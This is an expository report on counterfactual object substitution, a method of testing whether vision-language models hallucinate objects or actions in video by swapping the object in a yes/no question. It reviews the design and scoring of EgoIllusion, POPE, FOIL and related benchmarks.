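# Counterfactual object substitution: testing visual hallucination by changing the object in a question and keeping the action

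## What the test asks and what it is meant to detect

Counterfactual object substitution tests whether an AI model that answers questions about a video takes its answers from the footage. The tester shows the model a clip, for example of someone peeling a potato, and asks two yes/no questions: did the person peel the potato, and did the person peel the carrot? The second question keeps the action but changes the object to one that would have suited the scene, so the right answer changes from yes to no. The question about the potato is the original question, the one about the carrot is the swapped question, and the carrot is the replacement object. The two questions together are a question pair. The method's name is descriptive; Seth, Tyagi and colleagues (2025), who set out the procedure in *EGOILLUSION* for a benchmark of first-person video, call the step selecting and replacing objects.

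The test is for vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text. In the usual design, as Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe it in *HII-DPO*, a vision encoder turns the picture into numbers, a projector maps those numbers into the space that a language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. The language model retains what it learned from text, including which things usually go together.

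A visual hallucination is an answer that asserts something the image or video does not show. For video, *Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the answer must be fluent and plausible in context. Answering yes to the carrot question is such an error, which this report calls a wrong yes. One suspected cause is a context prior, an expectation learned from training data about which objects or actions go with a scene or activity. Yang and colleagues give the examples of a sink in a kitchen and a keyboard in an office. When they masked such objects out of photographs, models of several sizes and designs still named them. Their benchmark keeps only images that reliably produced this error, so it shows that the error occurs but gives little indication of how common it is.

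The other main suspected cause is yes-bias, a tendency to answer yes whatever the question. According to *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026), it occurs in many kinds of tasks with two possible answers.

The question is still relevant for larger models. *VTK-Bench* (2026), a diagnostic set of 300 items, tests for both a bias towards text and reliance on language priors. The bias towards text fell substantially as models grew, but reliance on language priors remained the dominant failure.

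### The four patterns of answers

A model that correctly answers yes for the potato and no for the carrot may have identified the potato in the person's hand. It could also have guessed, since random yes-or-no answers get both questions right one time in four, or it may have learned only that people peel potatoes more often than carrots. A single correct pair is therefore weak evidence, and a tester needs many pairs.

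Testers mainly look for yes answers to both questions. The model may have recognized a kitchen, a peeler and some vegetable, and accepted the carrot because carrots belong in such a scene. But the two answers alone cannot distinguish this from yes-bias, or from weak perception if the potato is blurred or half hidden behind a hand and the model cannot tell which vegetable it is.

A model that answers no to both questions is right about the carrot but wrong about the potato, perhaps because it missed the peeling altogether or because it leans towards no. Training can produce such a lean. *VaPR* (2025) reports that several standard models favoured yes even where no was correct, and that retrained versions began to answer no more often than yes. The paper attributes this shift to better perception. Even so, a lean towards no raises the score on swapped questions by itself. The test includes the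 original question because a tester who asked only about carrots would mistake this lean for resistance to hallucination.

In the remaining pattern, the model reverses both answers, answering no for the potato and yes for the carrot. A constant bias toward yes or no cannot produce this pattern. The model may have mistaken the potato for a carrot, or its expectation of a carrot may have outweighed what the footage shows. It may also have guessed. An error in the answer key would look the same, so reversed pairs are worth checking by hand.

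### Why the two questions match

The two questions use the same clip, action and wording, and differ only in the object word. If the answer changes, the object word must have changed it, provided the model would give the same answer when asked the same question twice. Poor lighting, a shaky camera or an awkward phrase affects both questions alike, so the tester does not have to measure them. If the model samples its answers at random, some of the changes are noise, and the tester has to repeat the questions to find out how many.

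If the model's answer changes when the object is swapped, the object word affected the answer. The model may have compared the word with the footage, or it may have responded to the word alone, since "peel" occurs with "potato" and "carrot" at different rates in text. Asking the same questions without the footage, the no-video control, helps distinguish between these explanations.

*ViLMA* (Kesen, Pedrotti and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of video captions, uses clips of unusual acts, such as drilling into a phone. It pairs each true caption with a false one that changes the object ("drilling into a wall") or the action. Two language models that received only the captions, GPT-2 and OPT, preferred the true one in 26% and 24% of cases, where guessing gives 50%. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, preferred it in 94%. The wording favored the ordinary event, but access to the frames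 was enough to overcome this. In an everyday cooking clip, the wording may instead favor the true answer. If the true object is also the most expected one, a model can get both questions right from the wording alone.

The replacement object also has to fit the scene, because a model can reject an absurd question, such as one about a person peeling a piano, without watching the clip. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, found this weakness throughout an earlier group of benchmarks, in which a model had to choose between a true caption of an image and an altered one. Many of the altered captions were absurd ("The grass is eating the horse") or ungrammatical. Hsieh and colleagues ran two programs that never received the image, one rating plausibility and the other grammar. On 9 of 10 benchmark tasks, these programs outscored the best of 17 CLIP models. A swapped question has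 no true caption beside it for comparison, but a model can still recognize an absurd one from the text alone.

The substituted object also needs to fit the context, because a context prior can produce a wrong "yes" only if the context suggests the object. A kitchen suggests carrots but not pianos, so a correct "no" about a piano doesn't show whether the model relies on context.

### What "counterfactual" means here

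In this method, "counterfactual" means only that the swapped question describes something that did not happen. The footage is unaltered, and the model does not have to imagine a different course of events. Kesen and colleagues similarly use "counterfactual", or "foil", for a caption that a minimal edit has made false.

Elsewhere, "counterfactual" often refers to reasoning about what would have happened. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of such questions, CounterVQA, in *Distilling Counterfactual Reasoning from Language to Vision*. For a clip of someone making coffee, one question is whether the person would still have added hot water to the mug if they had not poured the milk. The answer is yes, because neither step depends on the other, and a model has to work out causes to reach it. The carrot question is about a fact in its clip and requires no causal reasoning.

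Both senses apply in the hardest level of CounterVQA, where the questions are about events that never took place. In one clip the oven stays shut, and the question is whether the person would have finished cooking an egg if they had not opened it. A model has to recognize that nobody opened the oven before it can reason about anything else, and a question with a swapped object tests that first step on its own.

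Yang and colleagues use "counterfactual" in yet another sense, to describe photographs from which they have removed an object. Their method changes the image and can keep the question the same, which is the reverse of object substitution.

### Origin in image captions

The method comes from work on still images. In *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017) started with MS-COCO, a large collection of photographs with labelled objects and at least five human-written captions each. They paired object names from the same broad category, such as bicycle with motorcycle or bird with dog, then replaced one name with the other in a true caption to make a foil, a caption with exactly one wrong word.

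To make the error clear-cut, Shekhar and colleagues replaced a word only if more than one caption of the image used it, which suggested that the object was prominent, and they never inserted an object that was labelled as present. They then kept the hardest foils, those that a captioning program trained on MS-COCO rated most probable. This selection favoured errors that matched expectations learned from the data. The finished set holds 297,268 pairs of true and false captions for 97,847 images.

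The basic task was to judge whether a caption was correct. The best model reached 64% overall, against 50% for guessing, but it was right on 92% of the true captions and only 36% of the foils. People reached 93% overall and 95% on the foils by majority vote of three judges. Each true caption had one foil, so given its scores, the model must have accepted both captions in at least 55% of pairs, which is equivalent to answering yes to both the original question and the one with the object changed.

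The two models that Shekhar and colleagues analysed failed more often when the foil was close in meaning to the original word, and when either word was common in the captions. A uniform tendency to accept captions would not produce this pattern. Reliance on familiar objects would, but so would difficulty in telling similar objects apart, such as a cat and a dog, and the analysis does not distinguish between these two explanations.

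The wording of FOIL's captions also helped reveal which ones were wrong, a flaw that matters for every later test of this type. Shekhar and colleagues had trained a program on the captions without the images, and because it reached only 56%, they concluded that language bias was minimal. A year later, in *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018) trained their own text-only programs on the same data. One of these, which used only the set of words in each caption, reached 89%, and for 97% of the test captions the swapped word had the most influence on its decision. Shekhar and colleagues acknowledged the bias. A low score from one text-only program is therefore poor evidence that the wording is free of such bias. A vision-language model that has never been trained on such captions could not exploit this pattern, but one trained on similar pairs could.

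### From captions to actions

Because the foil object was never among the labelled objects, a model could in principle solve FOIL by listing what was in the picture. POPE, a later image benchmark, likewise uses yes/no questions to test which objects are present. To answer a question about an action, a model must also recognise what is done to the object. Suppose a carrot lies on the chopping board for the whole clip while the person peels only the potato. The right answer to the swapped question, "Does the person peel the carrot?", is no, even though the carrot is visible. A model that recognises every object correctly but assumes that a vegetable beside a peeler gets peeled will wrongly answer yes.

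The replacement object can be absent from the footage, or visible but unused. An absent carrot tests whether the activity leads the model to report an object that is not there, while a visible, unused carrot tests whether seeing the object leads it to report an action that did not happen. Huang and colleagues call the second error object-action fabrication and cite captions that describe a person dancing with a dog because both appear in the video. Seth and colleagues likewise separate active objects, which the person handles, from non-active ones in the background. The visible carrot probably tests the weaker skill, since Zamani and Ziaeetabar (2026) conclude in their survey, *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*, that current models identify visible objects more reliably than they interpret actions.

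Much of this testing uses egocentric video, which comes from a camera worn by the person performing the action. It shows hands and the things they hold at close range, so it suits questions about what someone did to which object. It also makes perception harder, because the camera moves with the wearer and the hands often cover the object.

Egocentric video collections usually come with narrations, short written records of what happens in a clip. For *Ego4D* (2021), a collection of 3,670 hours, annotators watched each clip, paused whenever something happened and described it as if to a friend on the phone who could not see the video. A typical entry is "#C picks up the detergent", where #C is the camera wearer, and entries average 7.4 words. For the EPIC-KITCHENS dataset, introduced in *Scaling Egocentric Vision* (2018), participants narrated their own recordings afterwards. Because such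 an entry already contains an action and its object, a question writer can turn it into an original question almost word for word and then replace the noun.

Video tests still use the idea in other forms. *TOC-Bench* (2026) replaces the subject of a question with a plausible object that is not in the video, so the correct answer becomes that there is no such object. Most of its replacements keep the noun and change a colour, a material or another descriptive detail.

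A question about a video may not need video to answer. In the *ViLMA* test of unusual acts, CLIP, which works from still images, scored within a fraction of a point of the best video model. One clear frame of a potato under the peeler is enough to answer the original question. The swapped question is harder to answer from one frame, because a "no" is justified only if the person peels no carrot at any point in the clip.

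## How EgoIllusion wrote its question pairs and what models scored

Seth and colleagues built EgoIllusion, which has more than 1,400 clips and 8,000 questions. To write questions whose right answer is no, they relied on narrations to establish that an event never happens in the clip. The object swaps are in one of the six tasks, visual object identification, which has 2,000 questions. The other tasks cover hand-object interaction, the order of events, changes in the state of objects, sounds, and open questions about how, why or where something happened. The best model scored 59% and people scored 86%, but these scores are averaged over the tasks, so they don't measure performance on object substitution alone.

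### From footage to lists of objects

Seth and colleagues took their footage from four existing collections. Ego4D-HCap, a captioned version of Ego4D, supplied 45.9% of the videos, EPIC-KITCHENS supplied 31%, and two smaller sets, EgoSeg and Trek-150, supplied the rest. Most clips last between 30 seconds and five minutes. The team selected clips by hand, keeping those in which the person does several different things. For instance, they kept a clip that moves from preparing ingredients to cooking and serving, but excluded several minutes of someone stirring a pot.

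EgoIllusion also uses scenes with partly hidden objects to make the questions harder. The partial view makes it more difficult to tell whether a wrong answer comes from a context prior or from weak perception.

Narrations name the objects that a person handles but often omit what stands in the background. To fill this gap, Seth and colleagues took the handled objects from the narrations and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, list every object visible in frames sampled from each clip. A subtraction then gave the objects that were visible but unused:

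background objects = visible objects − handled objects

In an example on Seth and colleagues' conference poster, the camera wearer in the narrations picks up a bowl, uses a blender and picks up a knife. GPT-4o's list includes scissors, a bowl, a knife and a spoon. Removing the handled objects leaves the scissors and the spoon as background objects. Another model, Qwen2-Audio, listed the sounds in each clip. People then corrected errors in the lists of background objects and sounds.

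The hand check matters because the subtraction compares names. If a narrator wrote "cup" and GPT-4o wrote "mug", the cup the person drank from would be listed as unused unless a checker noticed. GPT-4o also worked from sampled frames, so it could miss an object that appeared only briefly.

### Guideline F.1, step by step

Five annotators, all master's or doctoral students who knew computer vision, wrote the questions over four weeks after a training session. For object swaps, they followed guideline F.1 in the paper's appendix. Its inputs are a chronological list of events, each with a short caption and the objects involved, and a single list of all the objects in those events.

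In an invented two-minute clip, the narrations describe the camera wearer taking a potato out of a bag, peeling it with a knife, rinsing it under the tap and wiping the counter with a cloth. GPT-4o's list adds a kettle, a chopping board and a toaster. A checker sees that the toaster is really a bread bin and corrects the entry.

The annotator first infers the scene from the objects. A potato, a knife, a tap and a kettle suggest a kitchen, and the annotator makes sure the other objects fit that scene.

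Next, the annotator picks at least two objects from the list and replaces them with what the guideline calls "logically relevant new objects", which must not be on the list. The annotator replaces the potato with a carrot and the cloth with a paper towel. A kettle would not be allowed if the list includes the background objects, and a piano would not be relevant to a kitchen. F.1 has no rule on how similar or common the replacement should be, so the annotator decides.

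In the last step, the annotator finds the events in which the chosen objects appear, writes a question about each with the answer yes, and then replaces the object while leaving the action unchanged. The two objects in the invented clip produce two question pairs:

| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Did the person peel the potato? | Yes |
| Did the person peel the carrot? | No |
| Did the person wipe the counter with the cloth? | Yes |
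| Did the person wipe the counter with the paper towel? | No |

A published example has the same form: "Did the person cut the banana?" becomes "Did the person cut the orange?"

F.1 leaves some doubt about which objects count as new. It defines the list as the objects "present in the events", which could mean only the objects in the narrated actions. A kettle sitting unused on the counter would then count as new, even though it is visible. Elsewhere, the appendix gives the example of carrots that would suit the cooking but "never appeared", which suggests that new objects were meant to be absent from the footage. The annotators also had fuller narrations that included background objects. Most replacement objects are therefore probably absent from the footage, but the guideline does not guarantee it.

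### Asking about an activity, and asking why

In guideline F.5, a variant for the same task, the annotator starts from a caption that describes the likely activity, replaces objects as before, and asks whether the person used the object during that activity. For the invented clip, a swapped question could be "Did the person use a carrot while preparing the meal?" The annotator also writes a reason for each answer, which F.1 does not require.

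The two versions test slightly different things. Answering "no" to "Did the person peel the carrot?" is still right if the person washed a carrot, but answering "no" to the F.5 question is right only if the person did nothing with one. F.5 also names the activity, so a model could accept the carrot because "preparing the meal" suggests it, even if the model had not recognized the kitchen in the footage. Seth and colleagues report one score for object identification without separating the two versions, so the effect of naming the activity is unknown.

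Under guideline F.2, annotators put the absent object into an open question. They choose and replace objects in the same way but ask how, why or where, depending on whether the event describes a process, a reason or a place. The right answer to "Where did the person put the carrot?" is that the person did not do this. In the main text, "Where did the person leave their keys?" becomes "Why did the person leave their hat?" Because the question word changes as well as the object, the two questions do not form a pair in the sense used here. Seth and colleagues call the technique prompt injection, a term that in computer security usually means slipping instructions into a model's input. They instead insert a false premise, which can mislead a model for reasons unrelated to the scene.

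When asked "How did the person collect the nail?", Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, answered that the person used a magnet to get a small nail out of a machine's fuel injector. According to the answer key, nobody collected a nail. A yes/no question would have recorded this error as a one-word answer, without the invented details.

Open answers are harder to score. Seth and colleagues had a language model decide whether each answer implied that the object was present, then separately assessed whether the answer was factually correct. They used GPT-4o as the judge and added Gemini to reduce bias, but both were also among the models tested. Models scored between 50.1% and 57.3% on these questions, and people scored 80.1%. The paper describes results at this level as close to random guessing, but that comparison makes little sense for open questions. If half of the questions had false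 premises, a model that answered every fair question correctly and accepted every false premise would also score 50%.

### The hand-object questions are probably not object swaps

The paper contradicts itself about another task, hand-object interaction, which has 1,000 questions. In the main text, Seth and colleagues write that they replaced the handled object in these questions with an unused object from the same scene. In the invented clip, that would mean asking whether the person rinsed the kettle.

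Two passages in the appendix describe a different procedure, in which the object stays the same and the verb changes. The task description pairs an action that took place, such as picking up an object, with a contrasting one, such as throwing it. Under Guideline F.6, the annotator selects two actions three to five events apart, invents a contradictory action for each, and writes four questions, two with the answer yes and two with the answer no. The inputs listed in F.6 don't include a list of objects, so an annotator who followed it would have had nothing to choose a replacement from.

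In one published failure consistent with the appendix, Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked whether the person threw a pair of scissors. It answered that the person seemed to have thrown them aside on the floor. The correct answer is no, and the error is about what happened to the scissors.

The scores for this task therefore cannot count as results for object swaps. MiniCPM, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 66.9%, GPT-4o 66.7%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 61.8% and people 84.2%. If the annotators had followed the main text, the task would have measured how often models accept an object that is in view but that nobody uses, which no other EgoIllusion task is designed to measure.

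### Quality checks

Annotators flagged doubtful cases, and the team discussed them in weekly meetings. To measure reliability, Seth and colleagues drew 1,000 items at random from all six tasks, had expert reviewers check them, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The average was 0.78, which the paper calls substantial. As a rough guide, if two people judged yes/no questions and each answered yes half of the time, they would disagree on 50% of the questions by chance, and an alpha of 0.78 would mean they disagreed on about 11%. The actual sample also included open questions, and 0.78 is an average over tasks, so the disagreement rate for object swaps may be higher or lower. Two people can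 also agree on a wrong answer if they both trust the same faulty narration.

Three other people with a background in computer vision then took the test. Seth and colleagues shuffled the questions to keep true and altered versions apart, because someone asked about a potato and then immediately about a carrot could guess that one question had been altered. The three test-takers scored 88.4% on object identification. Their answers correlated only moderately with one another (0.58 over the whole benchmark), and some of the 11.6% of answers marked wrong may be due to errors in the answer key.

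### Scores on object identification

Seth and colleagues tested ten models, one of them in two sizes. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the scores don't measure what current models can do.

| Tested | Parameters | First-person video in training | Object identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | undisclosed | 73.9% |
| MiniCPM | 8 billion | no | 69.5% |
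| Gemini 1.5 Pro | undisclosed | undisclosed | 68.1% |
| VideoLlama3 | 8 billion | yes | 63.9% |
| InternVideo | 8 billion | yes | 60.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision (small) | 0.5 billion | yes | 60.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision (large) | 7 billion | yes | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NEXT | 7 billion | no | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 billion | no | 56.3% |
| ImageBind-LLM | 7 billion | no | 52.9% |
| VideoLlama2 | 7 billion | yes | 41.2% |

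If every original question is paired with a swapped one, half of the correct answers are yes, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%. Several models scored only slightly higher. GPT-4o, the best model, scored about 74%, and people scored about 88%.

Neither model size nor training on first-person video explains the ranking well. The small LLaVA-OneVision scored slightly higher than the version fourteen times as large. MiniCPM, the best open model, had no first-person video in its training data, while VideoLlama2, which did, came last. But the models differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show that such training is useless.

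VideoLlama2's score of 41.2% is surprisingly low. On 2,000 balanced questions, random guessing would almost never score that far below 50%, and a constant yes or no would score exactly 50%. Either the model got both questions wrong in a fair number of pairs, or the scoring went wrong. Seth and colleagues used string matching, a search for set words, to classify each reply as a yes or a no, and a reply that contained neither might have counted as an error. *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding* (Seth, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a later study of sounds with the same first author, found that string matching agreed with human judgment much less often than a language model did. But its sample included open questions, and string matching did worst on models that write long replies. VideoLlama2 does not write long replies, so its low score remains unexplained.

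Small differences in these results are not very reliable because the published figures are sometimes inconsistent. For example, Gemini's score on sounds is 52.5% in the results table and 58.3% in the text.

### More wrong yes answers than wrong no answers

Seth and colleagues also counted how many of Gemini 1.5 Pro's and MiniCPM's wrong answers were yes and how many were no. Yes was clearly more common in object identification, as in the other yes/no tasks. In one example, a video clip shows someone wiping an oil tank. When asked whether the person wiped it with a piece of sponge, Gemini wrongly answered yes and added that the person had picked up the sponge first.

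Either an association between wiping and sponges or yes-bias could produce this error. Models also answered yes too often to questions about sounds and the order of events, which had no swapped objects. Yes-bias is therefore probably part of the explanation, but how much of the error it accounts for is unknown.

The paper reports only the combined accuracy on original and swapped questions. If the questions divide equally, GPT-4o's 73.9% could mean that it answered every swapped question correctly and only 47.8% of the original ones. It could also mean that it answered every original question correctly and wrongly said yes to 52.2% of the swapped ones. Its lead over Gemini might come entirely from recognizing objects that were really there, so the table does not rank models by resistance to hallucination.

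Gemini and MiniCPM gave more wrong yes answers than wrong no answers, which narrows the possible range of their error rates on swapped questions. A wrong yes can occur only on a swapped question. Gemini got 31.9% of all questions wrong, so if half the questions were swapped, it gave a wrong yes to more than 31.9% of those and at most 63.8%. The same calculation for MiniCPM gives between 30.5% and 61%. F.1 would produce this equal split, but F.5 does not strictly require it.

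Another table in the paper groups results by the technique used to alter the question, but it cannot replace a score for swapped questions. "Adversarial sampling", the group that contains the banana and orange questions, accounts for half of the benchmark. Judging by the labels on the published failures, it combines object identification with hand-object interaction and changes of state. VideoLlama3 scored 66.0% on this group but 63.9%, 62.7% and 53.2% on the three tasks. An average cannot be higher than all of its parts, so either the group contains something else or one of the figures is wrong.

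The 2026 study of sounds, which uses 300 Ego4D clips, does report scores for the two kinds of question separately. For sounds caused by the camera wearer, Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes both video and audio, correctly answered 56.2% of questions about sounds that occurred and 27.3% of questions about plausible sounds that did not. An average of about 42% would have concealed this difference. All four models in the study did worse on the absent sounds. These results concern sounds rather than objects, so they cannot fill in the missing numbers for EgoIllusion, but they show why it is worth reporting the two scores separately.

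Seth and colleagues also sorted 1,000 wrong answers from EgoIllusion by hand. Perception errors were the largest category, at 48.6% of Gemini's mistakes and 43.7% of MiniCPM's. This category includes any failure to identify what is in the video, so these figures don't help separate weak perception from a context prior.

### The experiment with random objects

In a smaller experiment, Seth and colleagues did score questions in pairs. For each of 200 randomly selected clips, they replaced the main object in the question with a random one. A model got credit only if it answered both versions correctly. To test sound, they kept the question the same and added unrelated background noise to the clip. They tested the four models that process both video and audio: ImageBind-LLM, MiniCPM, VideoLlama2 and Gemini.

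All four scored below 50% on both versions. The paper presents this as a significant drop, part of which comes from the stricter rule. A model that is right on 68% of single questions, as Gemini was in object identification, would get both questions right in about 46% of pairs if its errors were independent, so a score below 50% may reflect the same ability as the higher scores in the main results. Guessing would give 25%, so a score below 50% does not mean that the models did worse than chance.

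Seth and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on language priors, meaning expectations learned from text. That is hard to establish with randomly chosen objects, because they often do not suit the scene. Failures on such pairs are at least as much evidence of yes-bias, or of trouble recognizing the original object. The experiment did not compare random and fitting replacements on the same clips or ask the questions without the video, though either test would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

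### Later models

Little testing on EgoIllusion has followed. Seth, Mei and colleagues (2026) used it in *EgoAVU* to see whether extra training would help Qwen2.5-Omni. They trained the model on about three million automatically generated examples drawn from 9,000 first-person videos. Its accuracy on EgoIllusion rose from 56.3% to 60.4%, a modest gain for so much data. The training videos came from Ego4D, which also supplied a large part of EgoIllusion's footage, so familiarity with that kind of video may have contributed. The paper gives only the overall score, so it is unclear whether the model improved on swapped objects.

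The same team's benchmark has yes/no questions about whether an object, action or sound occurs in a video. On the object questions, Qwen2.5-Omni rose from 50% to about 62% after training, while VideoLlama2, without such training, scored 20%. Guessing would give 50%, so VideoLlama2 did much worse than chance. A strong bias towards yes would have this effect if most of the right answers were no.

Work on newer models has used other tests. Kulkarni and Fazli (2025), in *EgoVITA*, cite EgoIllusion as evidence that models hallucinate, but they tested models, including Qwen3-VL, on other first-person benchmarks. *EgoCaptioner* (2026) compares much more recent systems, including GPT-6-Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on five first-person benchmarks, none of which is EgoIllusion. Nobody appears to have published a score on EgoIllusion's object swaps for a model of that generation.

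## Choosing the replacement object

Seth and colleagues left the choice of a "logically relevant" replacement to their annotators. Testers can also choose one in other ways, and the method affects what they can learn from a wrong "yes".

### Five ways to find a replacement

The invented potato clip can show how the methods differ if we add an untouched apple beside the chopping board. Each replacement object completes the question "Did the person peel the ...?"

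| How the tester finds it | Replacement | In the clip? | First suspect after a wrong yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An annotator picks something that fits | carrot | no | expectation from the scene |
| It is visible but nobody handles it | apple | yes | failure to link the action to its object |
| It often accompanies the true object | onion | no | expectation from the potato |
| A language model proposes it | cucumber | no, once checked | depends on the instructions |
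| It looks like the true object | turnip | no | failure to recognize the potato |

An annotator can spot an absurd or awkward question immediately, without statistics. But two annotators may disagree about what fits a scene, and a hurried annotator may write "carrot" for every vegetable. Readers also can't tell from the finished questions how strongly the annotator expected each object.

If the replacement is an object that is visible but not handled, the question writer doesn't have to guess what suits the scene. The subtraction from EgoIllusion can supply candidates, but most may not suit the action. Removing the apple, for example, would leave a kettle, a chopping board and a bread bin, none of which can be peeled. When the method works, it tests whether a model can tell who did what to which object. *H-POPE* (2024), an image benchmark, has a similar test for attributes. For a photograph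 of a red car and a blue bicycle, a question could ask whether the car is blue.

Replacement objects can be chosen by counting which objects often appear with the true one in labelled data. This method is repeatable and works for thousands of clips. But the counts don't depend on the action, so the candidates to replace a potato may include a plate and a saucepan as well as an onion. An object that often appears with the true one is also more likely to be in the footage.

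A language model can quickly propose replacements, including objects that no annotator labelled, and it can follow conditions such as "must be something people peel", but someone still has to check each one against the clip. Because the proposals reflect the model's own associations, the questions may be unusually hard or easy for a related model, and the tester has no simple way of knowing which.

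A replacement that looks like the real object tests recognition. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used a model to propose lookalikes for objects in photographs, such as a magazine where there was only a newspaper. The models it tested were correct on 97% of the true objects but only 78% of the lookalikes. Someone who wants to study context should avoid asking about turnips in a clip of potatoes, because a model that mistakes one for the other may be relying on the footage but misidentifying what it shows.

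The absent but expected objects, here the carrot and the onion, test resistance to context. A model can also wrongly say yes to them because of weak perception, so it helps to ask about several types of replacement in the same clip. A model that accepts turnips but rejects carrots and onions probably has trouble with recognition, while one that does the opposite is more likely to be following expectations. The tester therefore needs to record the type of each replacement and report the types separately.

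### Random, popular and adversarial objects in POPE

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du et al., 2023) compares three ways of choosing an absent object. Its benchmark, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), uses photographs and asks only whether an object is present, as in "Is there a chair in the image?"

They took 500 photographs from MS-COCO, whose labels cover 80 kinds of object, and wrote six questions for each. Three ask about objects in the photograph and three about absent ones. The absent objects come from one of three procedures:

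- For the random set, they drew three of the absent kinds by chance. A kitchen might get a giraffe.
- For the popular set, they took the three kinds that are most frequent in the whole collection but absent from this photograph. The kitchen might get a car.
- For the adversarial set, they ranked all kinds by how often they occur together with the objects in the photograph, then took the top three that are absent. The kitchen might get a refrigerator.

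Each set has 3,000 questions, and the answer to half of them is yes. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) point out in *RePOPE* that all three sets use the same photographs and the same yes questions, so a difference in a model's scores between sets must come from the absent objects. Video testers could copy this design by writing one original question and one swapped question for each type of replacement.

The popular and adversarial sets are based on what Li and colleagues found when they asked four models to describe photographs. On average, 42% to 55% of the objects a model made up were among the ten most frequent kinds in the collection. In photographs with a dining table, 56% to 66% were among the ten kinds that most often appear with one. These lists can overlap because an object common everywhere appears with almost everything. The adversarial ranking can likewise favor objects that are simply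 common, because it uses raw counts without correcting for how common each object is overall.

Li and colleagues then put the questions to five models. Three of them answered yes at least 95% of the time on every set, with accuracy between 50% and 54%, so the choice of object hardly mattered for them. The other two became less accurate from the random set to the popular set to the adversarial set. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 81.4% to 74.4%, and MiniGPT-4's fell from 77.8% to 68.3% to 66.6%.

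Accuracy understates the change, because half of the questions stay the same. The published figures allow a more direct measure. When half of the right answers are no:

wrong-yes rate = share of yes answers − accuracy + 50%

For InstructBLIP this gives 16%, 31% and 45%. In all three sets, it missed about 6% of the objects that were present, so the whole decline came from wrong "yes" answers.

Li and colleagues also argued that POPE is stable, because LLaVA's main score, F1, barely changed across four phrasings of the question. F1 combines the share of real objects a model finds with the share of its yes answers that are right. LLaVA scored between 66.7 and 68.7, close to the 66.7 that a model gets by always answering yes. LLaVA's answers could hardly vary with the phrasing, so the experiment is weak evidence of stability.

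### Where later models stand on POPE

*To See or To Please* (2026) reports POPE results for nine open models, using 200 questions from each set. Seven exceed 85% accuracy overall, and the paper calls the benchmark saturated. The wrong-yes rates, calculated as above, make that less clear. The table also includes the two 2023 models, along with LLaVA-1.5 results from a rerun in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026).

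| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial | Real objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 16% | 31% | 45% | about 6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27% | 46% | 50% | about 17% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) | 3% | 7% | 12% | about 21% |
| Pixtral (12 billion) | 22% | 30% | 47% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72 billion) | 0% | 2% | 2% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL (8 billion) | 1% | 8% | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL (32 billion) | 0% | 7% | 20% | 17% |

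The larger Qwen3-VL model wrongly accepted none of 100 random objects but 20 of 100 adversarial ones. A tester who used only random objects would have concluded that it does not hallucinate objects. Because each rate is based on 100 questions, the gap between the two Qwen3-VL models on adversarial objects could be due to chance, but the larger model's rise from 0 to 20 is very unlikely to be.

*SAVAA* (2026) shows the same pattern in results averaged over three image collections, though these results cover only random and popular objects. When the replacement is a popular object instead of a random one, the rate of wrong yes answers rises from 5% to 14% for the unmodified smaller Qwen3-VL and from 11% to 27% for the unmodified InternVL3.5. None of the models in these studies is among the strongest of late 2026, so the figures do not show how the leading systems would perform.

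Qwen2.5-VL seems almost never to report an expected object that is absent, but it also missed a quarter of the objects labelled as present. Either it is biased towards answering no, or some of those objects were not in the photographs. The second explanation is plausible because in Neuhaus and Hein's study, two people relabelled all 500 photographs and found that 9.3% of the yes labels were wrong and another 13.8% were debatable.

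The labels for absent objects had fewer errors, but the error rate varied between sets. In the random set, 1.6% of the "absent" objects turned out to be present or debatable, compared with 7.0% in the popular set and 9.5% in the adversarial set. An object that usually appears with the others is more likely to be in the picture, perhaps half hidden, where the first labeller missed it. Some yes answers about expected objects were therefore marked wrong when they were right.

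Label errors explain only part of the pattern. For InternVL2.5 with 26 billion parameters, the original labels give a wrong-yes rate of 4% on random objects and 20% on the other two sets combined. With the corrected labels and without the debatable cases, the rates are 7% and 18%. The gap is smaller, but the wrong-yes rate is still more than twice as high for expected objects as for random ones.

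POPE scores are harder to compare across papers than across sets within one paper, as Jayakumar and Thilak show with LLaVA-1.5. One way to read a model's answer is to compare the scores it gives to one token for "yes" and one for "no". LLaVA-1.5 produced neither token in 9,000 answers, because it uses different tokens for an answer in that position. This method turned 56% of its "no" answers on the adversarial set into "yes".

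### Trap items in MESH

*MESH* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a video benchmark, uses the opposite policy, choosing objects that do not belong in the scene. It takes its clips from television series and calls a true item a target and a false one a trap.

The first step in making an object trap was to identify the location of each clip. A vision-language model named the locations, and people corrected the names. Then another location was chosen that occurs in other clips but not in this one, and a language model listed objects found there but not in the clip's own location. For a clip set in a living room, the other location might be a classroom, and the traps might be a whiteboard and a teacher's podium.

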